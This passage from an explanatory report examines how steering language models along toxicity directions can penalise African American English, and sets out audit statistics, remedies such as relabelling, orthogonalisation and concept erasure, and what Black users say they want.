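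### Perplexity as the steering gets stronger

The tests so far need no steering. To find out what steering does, the auditor steers the model at several strengths and measures its perplexity on harmless text in each dialect. The perplexity-increase ratio compares the two increases:

R(α) = [P_dialect(α) / P_dialect(0)] / [P_standard(α) / P_standard(0)]

P(α) is the perplexity at strength α, and P(0) is that of the unsteered model. Dividing by P(0) is necessary because models often handle the dialect worse even before steering. In the GPT-2 experiments by Xu and colleagues, GeDi widened the difference between the dialects from threefold to almost 400-fold, so R was about 130.

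If R rises above 1 as the strength increases, steering is damaging the dialect more than standard text, which counts as bias. The direction passes if R stays close to 1 up to the highest strength anyone plans to use. A reasonable margin might be 0.95 to 1.05, or a difference of about 0.05 in the loss per token. The auditor should report both increases as well as R, because R is also 1 if steering ruins both kinds of text equally.

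The July 2026 study *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides a way to test the measure itself. Its researchers steered models *towards* the dialect, so R should fall below 1. Their validation results for Phi-4 fit this:

| Steering strength | Perplexity, African American English | Perplexity, Standard American English | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 121.9 | 26.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 113.0 | 27.5 | 0.89 |
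| 0.4 | 110.2 | 29.0 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 111.4 | 28.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 136.5 | 41.7 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 140.3 | 45.2 | 0.68 |

At the two highest strengths, steering made the model worse at both dialects, but R kept falling because performance dropped more on the standard text. A toxicity direction that pushes the model away from the non-standard dialect should lower performance more on that dialect and raise R.

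General benchmarks can't replace this test. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering against hallucination left three models' general knowledge and coherence almost unchanged. However, harmful requests succeeded 39 to 85 percentage points less often when the researchers steered during training. This side effect was beneficial, but general benchmarks could miss a harmful one just as easily.

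An auditor who tries many layers, strengths and groups will find some differences by chance. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for the side effects of steering, uses paired tests and adjusts the results for the number of tests in each group. A dialect audit should do the same.

Some steering methods may well pass such an audit. Kim and colleagues tested Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers an image generator away from unsafe content during generation. By their measure, it spoiled 0.6% of harmless pictures requested in African American English and 1.0% of those requested in Standard American English. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety prompt to the user's text, spoiled 43.6% and 20.2% respectively. The measure is crude, since it counts any large drop in how well the picture matches the request, and image generators differ a lot from language models. Still, the Safe Latent Diffusion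 result is a reason not to assume that every kind of steering penalises dialect.

### Blind ratings by native speakers

The July study's blind comparison, described earlier, is a good model for human ratings. Its researchers made sure that the 200 posts covered the main grammatical features of African American English. For example, 43 posts were chosen mainly for negative concord and 18 for habitual "be". For each pair of continuations, the raters answered three questions:

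- Which continuation better keeps the way the writer talks?
- Which follows more naturally from the post?
- Does either use the dialect in an exaggerated or stereotyped way?

Raters could rate the continuations as about the same, and were told to ignore capital letters and punctuation. The question about exaggeration matters because a model can fail by caricaturing the dialect as well as by dropping it. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.66 to 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

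To audit a toxicity direction, the raters should also compare steered and unsteered continuations of the standard versions of the prompts. If they prefer the unsteered text much more often after dialect prompts than after standard ones, steering is making responses to the dialect worse in particular. If they mostly see no difference, or prefer the unsteered text equally often after both kinds of prompt, this step finds no dialect bias.

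Two hundred posts are enough to detect only a fairly large effect. Suppose most raters prefer the unsteered continuation for 60 posts and the steered one for 40, and call the other 100 about the same. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 19.7. The July study found much larger differences, but a toxicity direction may have a subtler effect. The study also left out posts with slurs or explicit sexual terms, because models often refuse or rewrite them. A toxicity audit has to include these posts, since steering is most likely to change them.

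### Reclaimed and hateful uses of the same word

A direction can avoid over-flagging by flagging very little, so the auditor needs to test the direction on hateful posts as well as harmless ones, preferably with the same word in both. HateCheck and the reclaimed-slur corpus from April 2026 include such cases.

Suppose a threshold flags 60 of 100 reclaimed uses of a slur and 80 of 100 hateful uses. After complaints, a developer raises the threshold, and it flags 20 reclaimed uses and 40 hateful ones. Over-flagging has fallen by 40 points, but the share of missed abuse has risen from 20% to 60%. The direction separates the two kinds of use no better than before, and much of the missed abuse targets the people the change was meant to help.

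Both error rates depend on the threshold, so the auditor should also report the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A direction that reacts only to the word itself has an AUC of about 0.5, and it counts as biased if it also flags the reclaimed uses. A direction passes if it ranks the posts about as well as individual members of the community do and has low rates of both errors.

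Chance and colleagues found that community members often disagree about such posts, so a test set needs several raters for each post and should keep all their votes, not just the majority's. The auditor can then report separate results for posts on which nearly all raters agreed and posts that divided them. Recording whom the slur is aimed at also helps, because this influenced whether raters wanted a post reported.

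The auditor should also check for missed harm in dialect text without slurs. In the test by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, but only 26.9% of the same prompts in African American English. It flagged hardly any harmless prompts in either dialect, so an auditor who tested only for over-flagging would have judged it fair.

### Random directions of equal size

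Steering may harm dialect text more than standard text because the model already handles the dialect poorly, regardless of any bias in the labels. To test this, the auditor repeats the steering with random directions of the same length as the safety direction, applied at the same layers and strengths.

An audit needs more than one random direction for comparison. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards and away from social events in stories. At the two highest strengths, its single random direction lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. In Kuli's speech model, by contrast, four random directions hardly changed the emotion of the output. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) subtracted the effect of each of five random directions from that of the real one, and its main results barely depended on which of the five it used.

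An auditor can also compare the perplexity-increase ratio, R, for the toxicity direction with R for random directions. If R is 1.4 for the toxicity direction and between 0.97 and 1.04 for the random ones, the toxicity direction itself is probably the problem. If the random directions also give about 1.4, the bias isn't specific to the toxicity direction, but the steering is still a problem because speakers of the dialect get worse text.

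Random directions may be too weak a control, since activations vary little along most of them. A stricter control would be to shuffle the toxic and harmless labels, compute the difference of means between the shuffled groups, and rescale it to the safety direction's length.

### Five moderation systems in eleven languages

The October 2026 paper *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* shows why an audit should report both kinds of error and how to compare many groups fairly. It covers classifiers and languages rather than steering and dialects, so it is useful here mainly for its statistics.

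Gabriel Lars Sabadin, Nicola Harding and Sarah Kingston, who wrote the paper, have a commercial interest in its subject. Sabadin and Harding co-founded and work for Tuteliq AB, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Kingston, of the University of Lancashire, advises the company. Tuteliq's approaches include the kind the paper recommends, which judges what a message does instead of which words it contains. The paper discloses this and tests no Tuteliq product.

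The researchers tested a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and two guard models, Qwen3Guard (in two sizes) and PolyGuard, on HateCheck and its multilingual versions. The tests covered English, Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. The harmless cases resemble hate speech, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to criticise it, and the hateful cases contain no slurs or swear words.

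| System | Harmless cases flagged, English | Harmless cases flagged, lowest to highest language | Hateful cases missed, English | Hateful cases missed, lowest to highest language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list | 52.7% | 0.0–52.7% | 60.7% | 54.3–100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 39.1–61.8% | 42.1% | 18.6–54.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 22.7–49.9% | 15.0% | 15.0–72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 19.9–31.1% | 8.6% | 8.6–77.1% |
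| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 56.7–69.0% | 0.7% | 0.7–40.0% |

The Hindi test cases are in the Latin alphabet, which many people use to write Hindi online. The word list contains Hindi only in its traditional script, so it flagged none of the harmless Hindi cases and missed all of the hateful ones. All three guard models also flagged the fewest harmless cases and missed the most hateful ones in Hindi. Counting only false positives would therefore make Hindi speakers appear to be the best served.

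In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of harmless cases, its highest rate in any language, and missed 15.9% of hateful ones, second only to its rate in Hindi. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than individual native speakers at telling hateful cases from harmless ones. The guard models may have done poorly partly because their developers built them to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some systems may have been trained on it, which would make them look better than they are.

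### Why the gap between best and worst looks too large

The gap between the best-served and worst-served language in such a table will be above zero even if a system treats everyone equally, because chance alone will make one group look best and another look worst. This chance gap grows with the number of groups and shrinks only slowly as the test gets larger.

The October paper simulated groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 cases per group, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured error rates was 3.4 percentage points for two groups, 9.2 for ten and 11.1 for twenty. With 400 cases per group, the expected gap for ten groups was still 4.6 points.

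Resampling the data many times (bootstrapping), the usual way to put an interval around such a figure, doesn't solve the problem. The 95% intervals never included the true gap when it was zero, and included it only 64% to 76% of the time when it was 10 points.

In the paper's correction, the auditor randomly shuffles the outcomes across all groups, keeping each group's size the same, and records the new gap. The average gap over thousands of shuffles is the gap expected under equal treatment, and the auditor subtracts it from the observed gap. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. If a test set contains many sentences built from one template, the auditor has to shuffle whole templates, because those sentences tend to get the same result.

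Comparing each gap with the one expected by chance changes some conclusions. The word list's gap in over-flagging was 52.7 points, far above the 8.5 expected by chance. The large Qwen3Guard's gap was 11.2 points, about the same as the 11.6 expected by chance, so it isn't evidence of bias. But its gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, well above the expected 23.5.

An audit of identity terms needs the same correction. Suppose an auditor tests 100 harmless sentences for each of ten groups, and the flagging rates run from 5% to 16%, with an average of 10%. The observed gap is 11 points, but chance alone would produce a gap of about 9. According to the paper's simulations, an auditor needs about 200 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one group with a 20% error rate when the others have a 10% rate, and about 800 per group if that group's rate is 15%.

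### How audits mislead

The most serious mistake is to judge a steered model with a toxicity classifier that has the same bias as the safety direction. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran toxic-bert, a widely available classifier, on samples of tweets and found an average toxicity score of 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for Standard American English. If dialect alone caused that difference, a steered model could nearly halve its score by switching to standard English without becoming any less hostile, and auditors would count the loss of the dialect as a success.

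Researchers use language models as judges in dialect audits. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) compared responses to prompts in the two dialects using the classifier Detoxify, with GPT-4o as a second judge. A language model is not a neutral judge, since the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were less accurate on African American English. Kondapally and colleagues found larger gaps when texts were compared side by side, and larger gaps still when the dialects were named. An auditor who uses a model as a judge should therefore show it one text at a time and check a sample of its decisions against those of native speakers.

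Machine-generated dialect text can bias the results in either direction. The July study cites evidence that such text understates the effects of real dialect, perhaps because it contains fewer or simpler dialect features. But a clumsy translation can also make a system look biased when it is reacting to bad writing. Kim and colleagues used prompts translated by GPT-5.4, including a harmless one in supposed African American English that describes light "comin' through da window".

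The translations were checked for changes in meaning by translating them back and by measuring how similar each one was to its original. For harmless prompts in Chicano English, the similarity was 0.61, not much higher than the 0.56 between two unrelated prompts of the same kind. Chicano English also had the largest increase in false positives, at 28 points, so poor translations may explain part of that increase. The similarity measure might also handle dialect badly, and only native speakers could settle whether the translations are poor.

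Many texts labeled as dialect are tweets, and researchers inferred their dialect from location. Misclassified tweets can hide bias. For example, if 30% of the pairs had no dialect difference and the true gap in the rest was 13 points, the measured gap would be about 9 points. These pairs would also weaken the dialect direction. Native speakers should therefore confirm the dialect of at least a sample of the texts.

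Finally, an average can hide poor results for one group. The classifier that Kim and colleagues trained only on standard prompts was 95% accurate on average, but 68% accurate for the worst combination of dialect and harmfulness. Across their five varieties, the change in NSFW-T's false positive rate averaged about 9 points, but ranged from a fall of 8 in Jamaican English to a rise of 28 in Chicano English.

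The same can happen within one dialect. In the example with 500 pairs, suppose that 100 of the dialect versions contain a friendly swear word. Of these 100 pairs, 42 have only the dialect version flagged and 2 have only the standard version flagged, a gap of 40 points. In the other 400 pairs, the counts are 13 and 8, a gap of just over one point. The overall gap is still 9 points, although neither group has a gap close to that.

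## What reduces the bias, and what does each remedy cost?

Correcting the labels is the best-supported remedy, though the evidence comes from classifiers. Removing the dialect part of the direction takes less work and also deals with a skewed sample, which relabelling can't fix. Nobody seems to have tried either on a toxicity direction and then checked what the steered model writes in African American English. The case for using most remedies in steering therefore relies on arithmetic or on tests with other concepts, some of them in images.

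### Better labels

The easiest remedy is to tell raters which dialect they are reading. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, this made workers less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. But someone has to identify each post's dialect first, and raters who learn that certain words are harmless may let through real insults that contain them.

Raters who speak the dialect should do better still. In the invented example with five raters per post, wrong labels fell from 22% to 0.9% when all five knew the dialect. Recruiting such raters is feasible. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, used an online research platform to recruit 228 Black Americans familiar with the dialect and collected 8,654 judgments, paying two and a half times the US federal minimum wage. Labeling all 1.8 million comments in Civil Comments this way would be too expensive,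 but a steering direction often needs only a few hundred texts. The main objection is that the raters would have to read a lot of abuse, much of it aimed at their own community.

A developer can also keep every rater's vote instead of only the majority label. Each post then counts toward the toxic average with a weight equal to its share of "toxic" votes, and toward the harmless average with the remaining weight. This probably helps with reclaimed slurs, because a post that raters disagree about no longer counts as entirely toxic or entirely harmless.

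Using weighted votes does little about an error that most raters share. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts are in African American English, a fifth of the posts in each dialect are harmful, and every rater recognises the harmful ones. Raters call a harmless post toxic 34% of the time if it is in African American English and 10% of the time if it is not. With majority labels from five raters, the dialect's share of posts is 14.8 percentage points higher in the group labelled toxic than in the group labelled harmless, compared with 14.2 points with weighted votes.

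### Can training correct for bad labels?

Some methods correct for the bias during training and leave the labels unchanged. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* tested several of them on the Founta tweets. One method trains a helper model on only the dialect scores, to make the main classifier rely less on dialect. Others keep only a third of the data, such as the tweets that are hardest for a model to classify.

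For comparison, the researchers took tweets in African American English that raters had called toxic and translated them into standard English with GPT-3. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

| Training | False positive rate, African American English | Tweets flagged, African American authors | Tweets flagged, white authors |
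| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Helper model for dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling reduced dialect bias the most and also narrowed the gap between African American and white authors, but about three-quarters of the false positives remained. Training on the hardest third of the examples reduced dialect bias almost as much, but the classifier still flagged African American authors 1.8 times as often as white ones.

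Discounting particular words reduced the bias more but also lowered accuracy more. A helper model for swear words cut the false positive rate on harmless tweets containing swear words from 65% to 44%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%.

The researchers warn against using their relabelling method in practice, partly because GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American English. They recommend having people write the translations and recruiting raters who speak the dialect or are experts.

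### Comparing posts within each dialect

A developer can remove the dialect part of a difference of means by making dialect posts the same share of the toxic group as of the harmless group. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, dropping about 32 of the 72 dialect posts labelled toxic would do this, but it would also discard real examples of abuse in the dialect.

Averaging within each dialect uses all the posts. The developer subtracts the harmless average from the toxic average separately for each dialect, then averages the two results:

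v = w(toxic average − harmless average, African American English) + (1 − w)(toxic average − harmless average, Standard American English)

Here w is the weight given to African American English. Each bracket is a difference between posts in the same dialect, so the dialect vector cancels. In the example, the differences are (1.11, 0) for African American English and (1.67, 0) for Standard American English. Any average of the two, rescaled to length one, is (1, 0). At a steering strength of 4, the shift towards Standard American English falls to zero, from 26% of the distance.

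He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, use a formula that shows what this leaves out. They split the covariance between activations and a label into a part within groups and a part between groups. With dialect as the grouping, the part between groups is

q(1 − q)(t₁ − t₀)(m₁ − m₀)

where q is the share of posts in African American English, t₁ and t₀ are the shares labelled toxic in African American and Standard American English, and m₁ and m₀ are the two dialects' average activations. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.36 − 0.24) × (0, 3) = (0, 0.0576). To turn a covariance into a difference of means, one divides by the share labelled toxic times the share labelled harmless, which is 0.264 × 0.736. The result is (0, 0.30), exactly the dialect part of the original direction.

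In the earlier skewed sample, where every label was correct, the same averaging reduces the shift towards Standard American English from 91% of the distance to 0%.

But it doesn't correct any labels. Of the 72 dialect posts labelled toxic, 32 (44%) are still harmless, compared with 32 of the 192 standard posts labelled toxic (17%). If the mislabelled dialect posts share another feature besides the dialect, the direction will include that feature too. Suppose a friendly swear word appears in 40% of the harmful dialect posts, 40% of the harmless ones and no standard posts. Suppose also that the only harmless dialect posts raters mislabelled were ones containing the word. The word then appears in 67% of the dialect posts labelled toxic and 25% of those labelled harmless.

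The effect of within-dialect averaging now depends on the weight w. The plain difference of means would include 13.8% of the activation shift that goes with the word. Within-dialect averaging would include 8.3% if w matches the dialect's share of posts, but 20.8% if both dialects count equally. Only better labels bring this part of the bias to zero, and a developer who gave the dialects equal weight out of fairness would make it worse.

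Both remedies require knowing each post's dialect, and even people familiar with a dialect may disagree with how a corpus classifies posts. Sandoval and colleagues' raters, on average, disagreed that tweets from a collection of African American English contained features of the dialect. The remedies also require enough posts in the dialect. If only 1% of the 1,000 posts were in African American English, about four of those ten would carry a toxic label, far too few for a reliable average.

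### Removing a dialect direction

A developer who already has a toxicity direction can remove its dialect component by making it orthogonal to, or at right angles to, a dialect direction d of length one:

v' = v − (v·d)d

In the example, (0.98, 0.19) becomes (0.98, 0). Removing the overlap needs no toxicity labels, and it reduces steering's effect on harm only slightly when the overlap is small. But if the model itself links hostility with the dialect, so that the true harm direction has a cosine of 0.6 with d, the direction that remains has a cosine of 0.8 with the true harm direction. Steering would then have to be 25% stronger to have the same effect on harm.

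Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tested a related method on images. Directions for "necktie" and "beard" overlap because the two often appear in the same photographs, so adding a necktie could also add facial hair. The researchers trained many directions at once, with a penalty for overlap, until they were almost perfectly orthogonal and still detected their own concepts nearly as well. With too large a penalty, however, the directions would be orthogonal but meaningless. Xenos and colleagues also point to recent work on language models in which orthogonal directions did not guarantee independent behaviours, so a developer would still have to check the model's writing.

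Concept erasure goes further by changing the activations rather than the direction. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that a concept is undetectable by any linear classifier if and only if the groups have the same average activation. Their method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the part correlated with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. Among all edits that combine a linear map with a shift, this one makes the group averages equal with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

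This test of erasure used gender, not dialect. A classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies, and its true positive rate differed between women and men by 0.198 on average. Erasing gender from the activations reduced that difference to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the classifier was retrained on the altered activations, the difference rose to 0.158, presumably because the classifier had found other clues that correlate with gender.

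Singh and colleagues compared LEACE with their own methods on the same kind of task. With Llama 2 7B, LEACE reduced the difference only from 0.143 to 0.133. Matching both the averages and the spread of the two groups' activations reduced it to 0.085. In their dialect experiment, described earlier, matching the averages alone worked about as well as matching both. That experiment is the closest test of any of these methods on African American English, but it concerned sentiment labels, not toxicity.

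### Separating the parts without dialect labels

A sparse autoencoder can split a direction into parts that a person can inspect. Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a small one on the differences between unsafe and safe activations, then steered a model with each part and had a language model describe the effect. Removing the parts related to refusal from their "unsafe" direction changed the model's behaviour in the intended way. To reduce dialect bias this way, someone would have to recognise which part relates to dialect. A language model might describe that part as "slang" or "an aggressive tone", and a developer might then keep it.

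Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, automatically select the features that best separate the positive and negative examples, amplify them, and then compute the direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised steering success by 2 to 16 percentage points across six concepts, including sycophancy and political speech.

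That approach suits random noise but could worsen dialect bias. If African American English is much more common among the toxic examples, a dialect feature separates toxic from non-toxic examples well, so the method would amplify it. The method also works only on models for which someone has trained a sparse autoencoder.

Xenos and colleagues propose contrastive covariance steering, which keeps only the part of the difference of means that lies along directions in which the target examples vary more than examples of other concepts do. In their planted-topic test, described earlier, this removed nearly all of the topic from the steering direction, leaving a cosine of 0.071 between the two. The steering score fell by 12%, about a quarter of the loss with the ordinary direction, even though the method used no topic labels.

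This is the most encouraging result for anyone without dialect labels, but it may not carry over to toxicity data. In the example of 1,000 posts, 27% of the posts labelled toxic are in African American English, compared with 17% of those labelled non-toxic, so dialect varies more among the toxic posts. The method might therefore keep the dialect part. The original test also used ten concepts, whereas a toxicity dataset often has only two groups.

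### Changing how the direction is used

Lowering the steering strength needs no new data and shrinks the dialect shift in proportion, but it would let through some toxic text that stronger steering would have caught.

Steering only when a detector is triggered doesn't work if the detector has the same bias as the direction. A developer could avoid this by building the detector from the within-dialect direction too. In the example, a harmless post then scores 0 in either dialect.

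Another option is to subtract the toxicity direction and add a dialect direction back. If the addition exactly cancels the dialect shift, this is equivalent to making the toxicity direction orthogonal to the dialect direction, so it has no added benefit. A larger addition could counter the model's existing preference for standard wording, as in the July 2026 dialect-direction experiment. But if applied to everyone, it would also push the model's responses to people who write in Standard American English towards a dialect they didn't use.

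### Would the same speakers lose protection from abuse?

People who write in African American English are also targets of abuse, some of it in the same dialect. A system that flags less of the dialect may therefore protect them less. Advocates for affected groups worry about both errors. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cites a warning from the LGBTQ organisation GLAAD that crude moderation can fail to curb harassment while suppressing legitimate posts. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* likewise attributes both over- and under-enforcement to systems that understand language and context poorly. (The Board reviews content decisions by Meta.)

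Whether a remedy has this drawback depends on how it works. Raising a detector's threshold or lowering the steering strength reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Relabelling can do the same. In a manual check of 50 labels changed by the GPT-3 relabelling, 84% of the changes were judged correct. If that sample was typical, about 150 of the 954 tweets should have kept their toxic label.

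Erasing dialect can do worse. LEACE gives both dialects the same average activation, so any linear toxicity score must have the same average in both. In the skewed sample, 80% of the tweets in African American English are insulting, compared with 5% of the standard tweets. If harmless standard tweets score 0 and insulting ones score 1, the standard average is 0.05. If an insult also adds 1 to the score in African American English, harmless tweets in the dialect must score −0.75 to give the same average. Insulting ones then score 0.25, so a cutoff of 0.5 would miss all of them.

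He and colleagues prove the general version. If a task label and a sensitive attribute are correlated, no edit can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each task label, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the task. They measured how much erasure hurts task performance on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat one. Erasing the tube with LEACE cut a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Erasing it separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung cut the AUC only to 0.865. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, this second method helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly correlated.

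For text, that would mean erasing dialect separately among posts labelled toxic and posts labelled harmless, which relies on the labels being right. In the original example, more of the toxic-labelled posts are actually harmless in African American English than in Standard American English, so the difference between dialects within that group contains harm as well as dialect. The method erases the dialect difference within each label. Together, these two differences also cover the harm axis, so the method would delete the harm signal the developer wanted to keep.

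In the example, making the toxicity direction orthogonal to the dialect, or averaging within dialects, avoids this problem. At strength 4, the within-dialect direction moves text by 4 along the harm axis, compared with 3.92 for the original direction. Speakers of the dialect would lose no protection, as long as the model doesn't already link harm with the dialect.

### Does a model need the dialect to read a reclaimed slur?

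Dialect can be a clue to what a word means. In a hypothetical set of 100 posts that contain the same slur, 50 are in African American English, and 40 of those are friendly. Only 10 of the other 50 are friendly. A model that can detect the dialect could guess correctly whether a post is friendly 80% of the time, while one that can't would do no better than chance.

This is a good argument against erasing dialect from activations, but a weaker one against changing the toxicity direction. Making that direction orthogonal to dialect stops steering from pushing against the dialect, and leaves the dialect information in place. Erasure removes information that the model may rely on. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69.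 Models probably depend less on dialect than on parts of speech, so the damage should be smaller, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Erasure may also be less complete than it looks. A linear probe is guaranteed to score exactly at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, so a developer learns nothing from that check alone. In tests by He and colleagues on new photographs, nonlinear classifiers still recovered the erased facial attributes with an AUC between 0.863 and 0.903. Language models are also nonlinear, so they might still use dialect after erasure, which could be good or bad.

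A model that relies on dialect as a clue would be lenient toward anyone who imitates African American English, but not toward Black writers who use a reclaimed word in Standard American English.

### What Black users say they want

These remedies assume that a model should be able to write in African American English. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which dialect a model should use in seven applications, including a customer-service bot, a personal assistant and autocomplete for emails and text messages. For each, respondents could choose standard English always, African American English always, automatic detection of the user's dialect, a switch that the user controls, or no preference.

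Most answers favoured either standard English or the switch. Respondents leaned towards standard English in formal settings, especially email, and were more open to African American English in casual ones. Automatic detection was more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere. The online sample was small, and 81 people in it had at least some college education, so it can't represent all Black Americans. The researchers asked which dialect a model should use, not how people would feel if a safety mechanism changed it without telling them, but the wish for control suggests that most of these respondents would object.

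In a separate part of the study, the 228 raters judged text that GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral wrote from instructions and examples. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the presence of dialect features at 0.18 for transcripts of real speech and 1.18 for GPT-4o-mini's continuations. They mostly disagreed that the models' text was mocking, except for Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the human originals. A remedy that pushes a model hard towards the dialect could therefore produce a caricature, and a setting that turns the dialect on would need testing with the people it is for.

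### Disclosure and appeal

Users should at least be able to find out about, and object to, any bias that technical remedies leave. For content moderation, EFF recommends that companies explain when and how they use automation, audit it regularly for bias, and let users appeal and supply context. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) also quotes a principle that companies should remove content automatically only when they have high confidence in the process.

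These recommendations concern posts that a platform removes or restricts. Steering would need something different, because a steered response gives the user no decision to appeal. A developer could publish where the toxicity direction's labels came from, how strongly it steers the model, and how the model performed on harmless text in each dialect. The product could offer a button that keeps the user's own wording, or show a less strongly steered response beside the first. The less steered response might contain more real toxicity, so a company would probably want to offer it only when the model is continuing the user's own writing.

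Someone also has to read the complaints. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a site on constitutional law, the EU's Digital Services Act requires human review of a platform's complaint system as a whole, not necessarily of every decision. For dialect, that could mean having speakers of African American English regularly check a sample of steered responses, including ones nobody complained about, because the company would otherwise hear only from users who noticed the change.
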